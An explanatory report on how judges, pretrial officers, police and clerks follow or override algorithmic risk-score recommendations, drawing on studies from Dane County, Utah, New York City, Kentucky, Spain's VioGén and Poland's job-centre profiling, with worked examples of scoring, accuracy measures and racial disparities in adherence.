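# How officials follow or override algorithmic recommendations, and what that does to outcomes and fairness

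## Risk scores, recommendations and the officials who decide

Public officials use statistical tools that estimate how likely a bad outcome is, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a child's removal from home. Judges see these estimates before they set bail or pass sentence, parole boards before they decide on release, and child-protection staff before they choose which reports to investigate. Every US state uses at least one such tool somewhere in its criminal justice system, according to a 2020 survey cited in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Most of the tools are simpler than what people now call artificial intelligence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, concludes that most tools in criminal courts rest on older statistical methods, sometimes little more than adding up points for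 facts in a person's record.

### One case from arrest to outcome

The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* follows the case of a 27-year-old man in Dane County, Wisconsin. In May 2018, after 11 days in the county jail, he came before a court commissioner, who handles first hearings there. He had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. One case arose from a fight in which, according to the complaint, he threw his fiancée to the floor, punched her and took her phone when she called 911. The prosecution asked for $300 cash bail, and the public defender asked for a signature bond, a signed promise to return.

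The commissioner, Brian Asmus, also had a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool. It rated the man 3 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest and 4 out of 6 for risk of missing court, with no flag for violence, and recommended a signature bond without conditions. Asmus thought the case was "a close call" and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

Two months later the man came to court with no new offence on his record. In October he missed his 10 a.m. sentencing hearing because he thought it was in the afternoon. He turned up later that day, and the court dropped the warrant it had planned to issue. At the rescheduled hearing he received 30 days for theft and disorderly conduct.

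People who talk about "the algorithm" in a case like this tend to confuse five things. The first is the recorded facts, such as the pending cases and the missed date. The second is the risk score, a number computed from those facts. The third is the recommendation, the action that someone's rules attach to the score, here a signature bond. The fourth is the decision, which Asmus made. The fifth is the outcome, meaning what the court recorded of the man's later behaviour. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the scoring guide from the organisation that helps courts use the tool, counts an absence as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. The October absence probably doesn't meet that definition.

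Asmus's decision counts as adherence because it matched the recommendation, though he might have ordered the same thing without the printout. In the same building that day, a commissioner overrode the recommendation in another man's case. The recommendation was again a signature bond, but this defendant faced six felony charges, including bail jumping. The prosecutor wanted $3,000 and the commissioner set cash bail of $1,000, according to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *Can Data-Driven Pretrial Decisions Fight Bias?*. Nobody can observe how that man would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this gap in the data the selective labels problem.

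Officials often have private information, meaning information the tool lacks, that gives them grounds for departing from its advice. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, observed these hearings and estimated that they typically last three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 people passing through in an afternoon. During a hearing, the commissioner rereads the charges and a sworn police account of the incident, and hears from both lawyers. The defence may mention a job, a family nearby or years of residence in the county, none of which enters the PSA.

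### What the official chooses between

A defendant released on recognisance goes free on a promise to return to court. A signature bond adds a sum of money that the defendant may have to pay after missing court or breaking a condition of release. Greiner and colleagues explain that Dane County rarely tried to collect this money, so its signature bonds worked much like release on recognisance.

A defendant given cash bail must deposit the money before leaving jail and gets it back after complying, minus any restitution or fees owed to the court. In most states, a bail bondsman will pledge the full amount for a nonrefundable fee, usually 10 per cent. Wisconsin is one of the few states that have outlawed this business, according to Wisconsin Watch (2019). Wisconsin law allowed detention without bail, but the procedure was so burdensome that Dane County did not use it. Commissioners who doubted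 that a defendant should go free instead set cash bail, knowing that a high amount might keep the defendant in jail until the case ended.

None of these orders determines whether the defendant spends that night in jail. Some people pay their cash bail and go home, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because of a hold from immigration authorities or another court. Researchers often write "release" when they mean that a judge required no cash. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) use this shorthand in *Triage Score* and apologise for it.

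### From nine facts to a piece of advice

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development. Researchers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 US jurisdictions to find which facts best predicted a failure to appear, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. They chose nine facts, none of which requires an interview or includes race or gender. The number of points each fact carries depends on which event is being predicted.

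| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | | 2 | |
| Current offence is violent | | | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | | | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | | 1 |
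| Prior violent conviction: one or two / three or more | | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Failure to appear in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | 2 | |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

(The table has eleven rows of facts because two of them combine or extend others.)

The totals for failure to appear and new arrest then convert to scales from 1 to 6. For failure to appear, 3 or 4 points become a 4, and only the maximum of 7 points becomes a 6. For new arrest, 3 or 4 points become a 3, and 9 or more become a 6. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at 4 or more points.

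The scoring is simple enough to check against the Dane County case. The man's older pending cases give him 1 point towards failure to appear and 3 towards a new arrest. If his missed court date fell within the past two years, it adds 2 points to the first total and 1 to the second. Assuming he had no earlier convictions, his totals are 3 and 4, which convert to a failure-to-appear score of 4 and a new-arrest score of 3, the same as on the printout. Even if the fight counted as a violent current offence, he would have 3 violence points, one short of the flag. Had he been 22 instead of 27, the same record would have raised his new-arrest score from 3 to 4.

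According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA itself recommends neither release nor detention, and the rules of use published by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbid courts to merge its three results into one score. In Dane County, a local decision-making framework, in effect a fixed formula, combined the three results with local policy and produced one of four recommendations on money: a signature bond, cash bail of up to $500, cash bail of $501 to $2,500, or cash bail above $2,500. It could also suggest a level of supervision. Strictly, Asmus was following this framework's recommendation. The scoring is identical wherever courts use the PSA, but the framework is local, so the same man with the same scores could receive different advice in another county.

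### Where the value judgement enters

A risk score is a prediction. To turn it into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and data alone cannot settle that question.

Two officials can agree on a person's risk score and still disagree about detention, because they weigh the possible harms differently. Let *p* be the chance that a person will face a new arrest if released, and suppose that detention would prevent it. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble does harm *a*, and releasing someone who is then arrested does harm *b*. The expected harm is *pb* from release and (1 − *p*)*a* from detention, so detention does less harm only when *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). That threshold is 50 per cent for an official who weighs the two harms equally and 20 per cent for one who thinks the new arrest is four times as bad, so they would disagree about everyone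 whose risk falls between the two.

Kentucky drew such a line by statute. From March 2011 its pretrial officers used a checklist that ran from 0 to 24 points, with 14 and above counting as high risk. Judges could hear the risk level but received no recommendation. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14. That covered 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been granting such release in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a line matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4. A line at 2 would have pushed judges to be harsher than before. Moving the line to either score would not have changed the checklist or its predictions.

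The same separation appears in child protection. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has scored reports of possible neglect or abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since 2016. It estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years and converts this to a score from 1 to 20. The staff member who took the call uses the score to help decide whether the county should investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs the tool, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, and not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigators who then visit the family never see the score.

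### Measuring how well a score predicts

Suppose that 1,000 people are released before trial and police rearrest 100 of them. A tool had marked 240 of the 1,000 as high risk, made up of 60 of the 100 who were rearrested and 180 of the 900 who were not. Those 180 are false positives, a rate of 20 per cent among people who were not rearrested. The 40 rearrested people whom the tool missed are false negatives, a rate of 40 per cent among those rearrested.

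Accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out right. Here it is 780 out of 1,000, or 78 per cent, but a tool that flagged nobody would reach 90 per cent. Real figures can be even more lopsided. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism reports that during the PSA's first 18 months in Kentucky, 98.9 per cent of the people released before trial committed no new violent crime. A tool that never flagged anyone for violence would have been 98.9 per cent accurate for that group, but useless, because it would have missed everyone who did commit a new violent crime.

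Calibration is how closely the probabilities a tool gives match what happens. In the example, police arrested 25 per cent of the high-risk group and about 5 per cent of the rest, so a tool that gave those figures as the probabilities of arrest would be well calibrated. A tool that gave 50 and 10 per cent would be badly calibrated, even though it sorted people into the same groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that very few studies of these tools report calibration.

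Studies usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures only how well the tool sorts people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later arrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. In the example, the tool orders 48 per cent of such pairs correctly and gives both people the same score in 44 per cent, so its AUC is 0.48 plus 0.22, or 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

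That 0.70 is about what real tools achieve. A systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and the commercial tool COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. A tool in that range does better than chance, but in many pairs it ranks the wrong person higher or gives both the same score. The figures also cover only people who were released, since people held in jail cannot skip court. An AUC also doesn't determine where to set the threshold for high risk. Marking more people as high risk reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and these error rates may differ between groups, which gives rise to disputes about fairness.

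### Three questions to keep apart

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise their review around three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the official, and whether decisions improve when the official has it. They write the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), a function of recorded facts *X*, and the judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is private information and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. *U* improves the judge's predictions and *ε* worsens them, so the AUC of *f* is not enough to tell whether the tool or the judge predicts better.

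Judges' predictions are hard to compare with the tool's because judges record decisions and seldom predictions. A judge might set a high cash bail because they expect the defendant to flee, or as a deterrent. To learn whether the tool improves decisions, researchers need to compare officials who have the printout with officials who do not, and they need a standard for what counts as a better decision. The Dane County man's return to court in July was consistent with the PSA having helped, as the reporters concluded, but equally consistent with Asmus having been about to release him anyway.

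Predicting outcomes, outperforming a judge and improving the judge's decisions are separate tests, and a tool that passes one may fail the next. A tool can predict outcomes and still do no better than a judge who has read the police account. It can do better than a judge working alone without improving the judge's decisions, if the judge overrides it in the wrong cases. If judges mostly ignore it, its accuracy has little effect on their decisions.

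## How often recommendations are followed, and in which cases

When an official's decision matches a tool's recommendation, the official might have made the same decision without it. Adherence, the share of cases in which the two match, is therefore different from influence, which is how much showing officials the recommendation changes their decisions. Researchers can compute adherence from case files, but to measure influence they also need decisions that officials made without the recommendation, which ordinary files rarely contain once a tool is in use.

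### Agreement with advice that the judge never saw

In Dane County and four counties in Utah, researchers worked out the PSA recommendation for every case, then randomly chose whether to show it to the judge. This lets them measure how often judges' decisions matched recommendations they had not seen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the Dane County figures below, and Imai and colleagues report the Utah figures. "Release" means a signature bond in Dane County and release on recognisance in Utah. Each figure is a percentage of all the cases in its column.

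| Recommendation and decision | Dane County, advice withheld | Dane County, advice shown | Utah, advice withheld | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool favours release, judge releases | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Tool favours release, judge sets cash bail | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Tool opposes release, judge releases | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Tool opposes release, judge sets cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
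| **Agreement (first and fourth rows)** | **69.9** | **75.5** | **42.3** | **48.3** |

Dane County's commissioners matched the PSA's recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9 per cent) when it was hidden from them, and in 716 of 948 cases (75.5 per cent) when they had the printout. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase is probably between about 2 and 10 points. Most of the 75.5 per cent agreement would have occurred without the PSA.

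The 69.9 per cent agreement also does not mean that the commissioners and the PSA picked out the same people. Without the printout, commissioners ordered signature bonds in 74.8 per cent of cases, so recommending a signature bond for every defendant would have matched their decisions more often than the PSA did, without using any information about the defendants.

The Utah judges were much harsher. They decided from paper files, with no hearing, and without the PSA they released only 18.3 per cent of people on recognisance, although the tool favoured release for 66.0 per cent. They set cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases (the figure in the table), which is four in five of the cases where the tool recommended release (52.7 out of 66.0). Decisions matched release recommendations 20 per cent of the time when the judges could not see them and 28 per cent when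 they could. Decisions matched recommendations against release about 85 per cent of the time either way.

Adherence was much lower in Utah (48.3 per cent) than in Dane County (75.5 per cent). But showing officials the advice raised agreement by about the same amount in both places, 6.0 percentage points in Utah and 5.6 in Dane County.

### How many decisions changed

The printout may have changed more than 5.6 per cent of decisions, because the 5.6-point rise in agreement is a net effect. Some commissioners may have moved towards the recommendation and others away from it. The printout also lists the scores and the criminal history behind them, so a commissioner who had planned a signature bond might notice a missed court date and set cash bail, even though the recommendation was a signature bond.

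Let *g* be the share of cases in which the printout turns disagreement into agreement, and *l* the share in which it turns agreement into disagreement. The experiment measures only the difference, *g* − *l*, which is 5.6 percentage points. If *l* is zero, the printout changed 5.6 per cent of decisions. At most, *g* is 30.1 per cent, the share of cases in which commissioners without the printout disagreed with the recommendation. Then *l* would be 24.5 per cent, and the printout would have changed more than half of all decisions. That is hard to believe, since the printout would have to turn every disagreement into agreement while turning agreement into disagreement in about a quarter of all cases. But we cannot rule it out from the agreement rates alone, because nobody can observe the same hearing both with and without the printout.

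The same arithmetic gives a range for how much of the agreement would have occurred without the printout. If the printout never led a commissioner to depart from the recommendation, 69.9 of the 75.5 points of agreement, or 93 per cent, would have occurred anyway. Even in the extreme case, the figure is 45.4 points, or three-fifths of the agreement.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a court's totals. Commissioners matched 89 per cent of signature bond recommendations with the printout and 85 per cent without it. For cash bail recommendations, they matched 52 per cent with it and 43 per cent without it. The first change reduces cash bail and the second increases it. Overall, commissioners set cash bail in 25.6 per cent of cases with the printout and 25.2 per cent without it, so the cash bail rate alone would suggest that the PSA had no effect.

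### A quarter of a million arraignments in New York

The New York City data cover far more cases but have no comparison group. Staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency interview people in holding cells before arraignment, their first court appearance, and score them from 0 to 25. Unlike on the PSA, a high score means the person is likely to attend every court date. The judge, the prosecution and the defence then receive one of three recommendations: release on recognisance, "consider all options", or do not release on recognisance.

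*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognisance in 88 per cent of cases, and judges ordered it in 63 per cent. The adherence figures below leave out the 4 per cent of cases with the middle recommendation, since any decision is consistent with it.

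| Most serious charge | Tool favoured release | Judges followed advice to release | Judges followed advice not to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges followed it for 30 per cent of people, releasing them on recognisance. They overrode it for the rest, releasing 29 per cent under supervision and setting bail or ordering detention for 41 per cent. Judges followed the recommendation far more often in assault cases (48 per cent) than in firearm and weapon cases (11 per cent).

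The tool's purpose does not explain this pattern. The tool predicts whether people will return to court, and people facing violent felony charges are more likely than others to do so. New York law requires judges to choose whatever will reasonably assure a person's return, and it does not allow them to set bail because they think someone is dangerous. Judges who set bail in gun cases may still be thinking about public safety. They may also be following the statute's list of factors to consider, which since 2022 has included any history of using or possessing firearms.

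Judges also followed the same recommendation more often for some people than for others. A score from 19 to 25 leads to a release recommendation, whatever the charge. In violent felony cases, judges released 39 per cent of people with the full 25 points, 29 per cent of those with 23 or 24, and 17 per cent of those with 19 to 22.

The boroughs differed most over nonviolent felonies. Judges followed release recommendations in 72 per cent of these cases in the Bronx and 58 per cent in Brooklyn, but in only 39 to 43 per cent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. The Bronx's higher rate does not necessarily mean that its judges trusted the tool more, because outside violent felonies they released more people whatever it recommended. They were also the most likely to reject recommendations against release, which they followed in 67 per cent of nonviolent felony cases, compared with 91 to 97 per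 cent in the other boroughs, and in only half of misdemeanour cases.

Judges also became less likely to follow release recommendations in violent felony cases over time. They followed 44 per cent in early 2020, before the pandemic took hold, and 33 per cent in the last quarter of that year. In Queens the rate then fell from 38 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2023. All of these changes came after the city introduced the current version of the tool in late 2019.

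### Similar advice, unequal adherence

New York's recommendations were almost identical across racial groups. In violent felony cases, the tool favoured release for 78 per cent of Black and Hispanic people and 77 per cent of white people. Judges followed that advice for 26 per cent of Black people, 32 per cent of Hispanic people and 43 per cent of white people. They set bail or ordered detention for 44 per cent of Black people, 39 per cent of Hispanic people and 29 per cent of white people. Similar recommendations led to unequal decisions because judges followed them more often for white people than for Black or Hispanic people, a pattern called selective adherence.

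Goh and colleagues then adjusted for borough, year, age, gender, charge, criminal history and housing. The Black-white gap in release shrank from 17 points to 9, and the gap in bail from 15 to 6. They attribute the reduction largely to judges giving too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing. They caution that the results do not necessarily indicate overt racial bias.

The remaining 9 points could reflect bias, or they could reflect facts missing from the data, which held only broad categories of charge and no record of what the prosecutor asked for. The part of the gap that disappeared may also be unfair. If judges treat an old warrant as more serious than it is, and one group has more old warrants, that group will spend more time in jail for no good reason, even if the judges never think about race.

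Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation at all. If the judges hadn't, the 17-point gap reflects their ordinary bail decisions about people who scored well on the tool. The inequality would be just as real, but it would not be a reaction to the tool.

### Which recommendations judges override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool, which is not the PSA, recommends detention only for people with the top score for risk of a new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 54 per cent of those for detention and 12 per cent of those for release.

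Judges rejected 54 per cent of detention recommendations and 12 per cent of release recommendations, but release recommendations were about five times as common. Judges were therefore harsher than the recommendation in roughly 10 per cent of all cases and more lenient in roughly 9 per cent.

Judges rejected half of the detention recommendations but still paid attention to them. The judges saw a score from 1 to 6 that condenses a finer points total, so people just below the cutoff between 5 and 6 closely resemble people just above it. Yet release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at that cutoff. The displayed score and the recommendation both change there, so the drop measures their combined effect. This is good evidence of influence even without a randomised trial, but only for people near the cutoff.

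*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) found that judges followed the recommendation in 53 per cent of 8,486 cases in a large southeastern county that used the PSA. They overrode 3,635 of 6,619 detention recommendations (55 per cent) and 352 of 1,867 release recommendations (19 per cent). Many of the overrides brought decisions closer to what the PSA scores alone would suggest. The county's rules for turning scores into recommendations did not include detention. Pretrial services staff added that recommendation themselves, and they made it for 53 per cent of the people with the lowest possible score for a new arrest.

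In both of these places judges were more likely to override harsh advice, while in Utah and in New York's felony cases they were more likely to override lenient advice. Judges mostly override towards the release rate they already prefer, rather than consistently towards harshness or leniency.

If a judge ranks defendants by risk exactly as the tool does but draws the line for release in a different place, all of the judge's overrides will go in one direction, and their share of cases will equal the difference between the tool's release rate and the judge's. Any overrides beyond that difference are split evenly between lenient and harsh ones. They arise because the judge ranks people differently or cares about something other than risk.

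| Court, with advice shown | Tool favours release | Judge chooses release | Cases with an override | Overrides due to the gap in release rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 64.7% | 74.4% | 24.5% | 9.7% |
| Utah | 64.1% | 23.6% | 51.7% | 40.5% |
| Southeastern county | 22.0% | 60.7% | 47.0% | 38.7% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 84% | 83% | 18% | about 1% |

(All figures are percentages of all cases. "Release" means leaving jail in the southeastern and mid-Atlantic rows, and the judge's order in the other two.)

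In Utah and the southeastern county, about four-fifths of the overrides result from the gap between the share of people judges released and the share the tool recommended releasing. In the mid-Atlantic city, almost none do. Judges there released nearly the same share of people as the tool recommended, but they disagreed with its recommendation in 18 per cent of individual cases. That court had the fewest overrides, and they had the least to do with a general preference for more or less detention.

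The seriousness of the charge also strongly predicts whether judges follow a recommendation, at least in New York. After adjusting for other recorded facts, Goh and colleagues found that judges were 52 percentage points less likely to follow a release recommendation for a violent felony than for a misdemeanour. Women facing violent felony charges were 17 percentage points more likely than men to receive the recommended release.

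Criminal history predicts overrides even though the tools already include it in their scores. New York judges followed release recommendations less often for people with recent warrants, a recent conviction or a pending case. People with no current address were almost half as likely to receive the recommended release as people who had spent three years or more at their last two addresses. All of these facts had already lowered the person's score, which was still high enough for a release recommendation. Goh and colleagues call this overrating the risk factors.

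Another explanation is that judges require a higher score before they release anyone. People with old warrants tend to have lower scores, so a stricter standard would produce some of the same pattern. I doubt it explains all of it, because the differences in risk are so small.

Among people with 25 points, 96 per cent attended every court date, compared with 93 per cent of those with 23 or 24 points. Yet in nonviolent felony cases, judges released 71 per cent of people with 25 points and only 54 per cent of those with 23 or 24.

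In the mid-Atlantic data, too, people who received harsh overrides had more prior arrests and convictions than others with a release recommendation, and they were more often on probation or parole. They were also more likely to be non-white, be homeless, have no telephone number on file or live in another state. People who received lenient overrides had shorter records. In the southeastern county, each extra point on the PSA's new-arrest scale raised the odds of a harsh override by 64 per cent and cut the odds of a lenient one by about a quarter. Judges there seem to have responded to the score, or to the record it was based on, as well as to the recommendation.

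Judges also differ in how they respond to recommendations. In the mid-Atlantic city, cases go to whichever judge is on shift, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants with similar recommendations. Angelova and colleagues found that the assigned judge still had a strong effect on whether a defendant was released. Since the recommendation doesn't depend on the judge, some judges must override more often than others, or in a different direction.

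### Where officials almost never override

Spanish police have used a tool called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much police protection the woman receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) describes a version with 35 indicators and five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Officers using that version left the assigned level unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

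Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, took the 95 per cent figure from a 2014 publication. Spanish officials gave a similar number to reporters for The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), and Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, still cites the figure from Eticas. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) describes a new version of the system, VioGén 2, which can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information, so the 95 per cent figure may not apply to it.

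According to Eticas, the rules also allowed officers to raise the risk level but not lower it. At least one case does not fit this account. In 2020, a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect a woman properly (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). The software had rated her risk as low, and officers lowered it to "unappreciated" without making further inquiries.

When officers followed the tool, they were mostly accepting low ratings. In 2021, 87 per cent of active cases had one of the two lowest ratings. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, and found that 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk. Because so many women were rated low, some killings would occur in that group even if the tool sorted cases fairly well. But a woman whose rating was too low depended on an officer to raise it, and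 officers rarely changed ratings.

Eticas concludes that officers were delegating their judgement to the system. The 95 per cent figure cannot show that, because an officer who independently agreed with the rating would also leave it unchanged. To distinguish delegation from agreement, researchers would need ratings by officers who had not seen the software's answer. But researchers whom Eticas cites consider a control group impossible here for legal, ethical and social reasons.

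Clerks in Polish job centres followed recommendations even more consistently. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of data, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, were offered little in practice. Clerks could refuse the software's result, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and some feared trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned their decision. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's profile, according to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

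Even here, the override rate may understate how much discretion clerks used, because they entered much of the data themselves during an interview. For example, they had to fit a person's main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 set answers, and a clerk who chose the answer that led to the desired profile had no need to override the result. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations, and that some people learned to game the questions. In many areas the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. After a defeat in Poland's Constitutional Court in 2018, the government moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

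### Why these rates do not form a ranking

The figures are above 99 per cent for Poland, 95 for Spain, 82 for the mid-Atlantic city, 75.5 for Dane County and 48.3 for Utah. Ranking them would be a poor guide to how much officials in each place rely on their tools.

The studies define adherence differently. In the mid-Atlantic city, a judge adhered to a release recommendation if the defendant went home, even after paying money bail. In New York, only release on recognisance counted. Counting supervised release as well would have raised adherence to release recommendations in violent felony cases from 30 to 59 per cent, and adding people who paid their bail would have raised it further.

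The threshold for recommending release matters just as much. Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release far more often than judges had been granting it. If judges had kept deciding as before, they would have overridden the recommendation in at least 58 per cent of cases. If the threshold had matched their existing practice, that minimum would have been close to zero, so adherence could have been much higher with the same decisions.

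Officials in two places with the same threshold and definitions could still make different decisions without the tool. Suppose officials in one county would have agreed with the tool 80 per cent of the time without seeing it, and officials in another 50 per cent. If both counties report 80 per cent adherence, the tool has raised agreement by 30 percentage points in the second county and not at all in the first.

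## Why officials follow or override a recommendation

A Dane County commissioner who switches from cash bail to a signature bond after reading the PSA printout may have learned something about the defendant, may have found a way to share the blame if the release goes badly, or may simply trust computers. Each of these would raise agreement with the tool, so researchers cannot use agreement rates alone to distinguish them. Instead, they look for situations in which the explanations predict different decisions.

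### Adding the score to what the official already knows

The simplest explanation is that officials treat the risk score as evidence. An official estimates the risk from the file and the hearing, sees the score, and revises the estimate. To do this well, the official needs to know how accurate the score is and how much of it reflects information the official has already considered.

A judge can easily count the same fact twice, once from the file and once from the tool's score. Suppose 10 per cent of defendants miss court (odds of 1 to 9), and a past missed date triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A judge who reads about the missed date in the file should arrive at 25 per cent. If the tool's score is high only because of that missed date, the score adds no information, and a judge who treats it as new evidence will triple the odds again to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent.

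According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they also counted information twice when the predictions overlapped with what they already knew. When the AI agrees with a radiologist, the first error makes the radiologist's revision too small and the second makes it too large. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also held on to their first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate than people were.

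Double counting could explain part of what Goh and colleagues call overrating the risk factors in New York, if judges there looked at the score and then counted the same past warrants against people again. But a judge who never saw the score could also have given the warrants too much weight.

Officials also have information that the tool lacks, and they can sometimes tell when its recommendation is based on very little. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, compute a risk score and pass a recommendation to the court. They can override the tool's recommendation if they give a written reason. One officer described a person arrested for the first time, on an arson charge. The tool recommended release because the person had no criminal history. The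 officer thought the empty record meant that nobody knew much about this person, and recommended release only with a plan agreed with a local mental health and social services agency.

If recommendations influence officials only by changing their beliefs, a recommendation that contains no new information about the defendant should have no effect on their decisions. Better evidence about the score's accuracy should also change how much they rely on it.

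### Caring about something the tool does not predict

An official can fully accept a risk score and still reject the recommendation. Another of Riley's officers described a daily heroin user with no home, job or family, who would go straight back to using after release and might die. The Virginia tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, but this officer also counted harm to the defendant as a safety concern and overrode release recommendations for that reason. Riley points out that a different officer with the same worry might recommend release with drug counselling, so we can't predict the direction of an override just from knowing that an official cares about addiction.

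More accurate scores would not remove overrides like these, because the official does not dispute the prediction. Researchers can look for such aims in court records by examining a factor that raises predicted risk but gives officials another reason to be lenient. Youth is the best candidate, since it raises the PSA's new-arrest score but sentencing judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who considers only future crime would follow a harsh recommendation for a 20-year-old as readily as for a 40-year-old with the same score.

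In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges using a sentencing tool departed from it systematically, for example by being lenient towards young defendants. They take this leniency as a sign that the judges had other objectives. Doubt about how the tool treats age explains the pattern more easily than random error or general distrust of the tool, which would not favour one age group. A judge who thinks that young people grow out of crime quickly may consider the score too high, and will then make the same decisions as a judge who accepts the score and shows mercy.

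### Kentucky before and after the recommendation

People tend to see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when the judge jails someone who would have behaved well. According to Albright, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal in 2021 after a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

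Albright built a model around this asymmetry. In it, a judge weighs the damage to their reputation from misconduct after release against the harm of detention resulting from money bail, each multiplied by its probability. A recommendation to release reduces the reputational damage because the judge can say the advice came from someone else. More people should then go free, even if the judge's view of their risk stays the same. If recommendations only convey predictions, they should not change the decisions of a judge who already knows the risk level.

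Most places introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes this prediction untestable, but Kentucky introduced them separately. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and received a decision within minutes. At first, the officer could choose whether to mention that the checklist rated the person low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high, but did not give the points. A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 kept the same checklist, required officers to mention the level, and added the recommendation for people rated low or moderate. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

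Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Albright left out those offences because this change would have altered the mix of people reaching the judges.

One of Albright's comparisons includes everyone. Only people rated low or moderate gained a recommendation when the law took effect in June 2011. If judges had become more lenient for some unrelated reason, people rated high should have benefited too. Albright therefore subtracted the change in the high group from the change in the low and moderate groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Before the law, 31 per cent of low and moderate cases received bail without a money condition. Albright estimates that the law raised this share by 15 percentage points, or about 50 per cent.

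The rate increased at every score from 0 to 13. For people who scored 0, it rose about 15 percentage points from 60 per cent, and for people who scored 13, it rose 10 percentage points from 18 per cent. The law produced the largest proportional increase for people whom judges had been reluctant to release.

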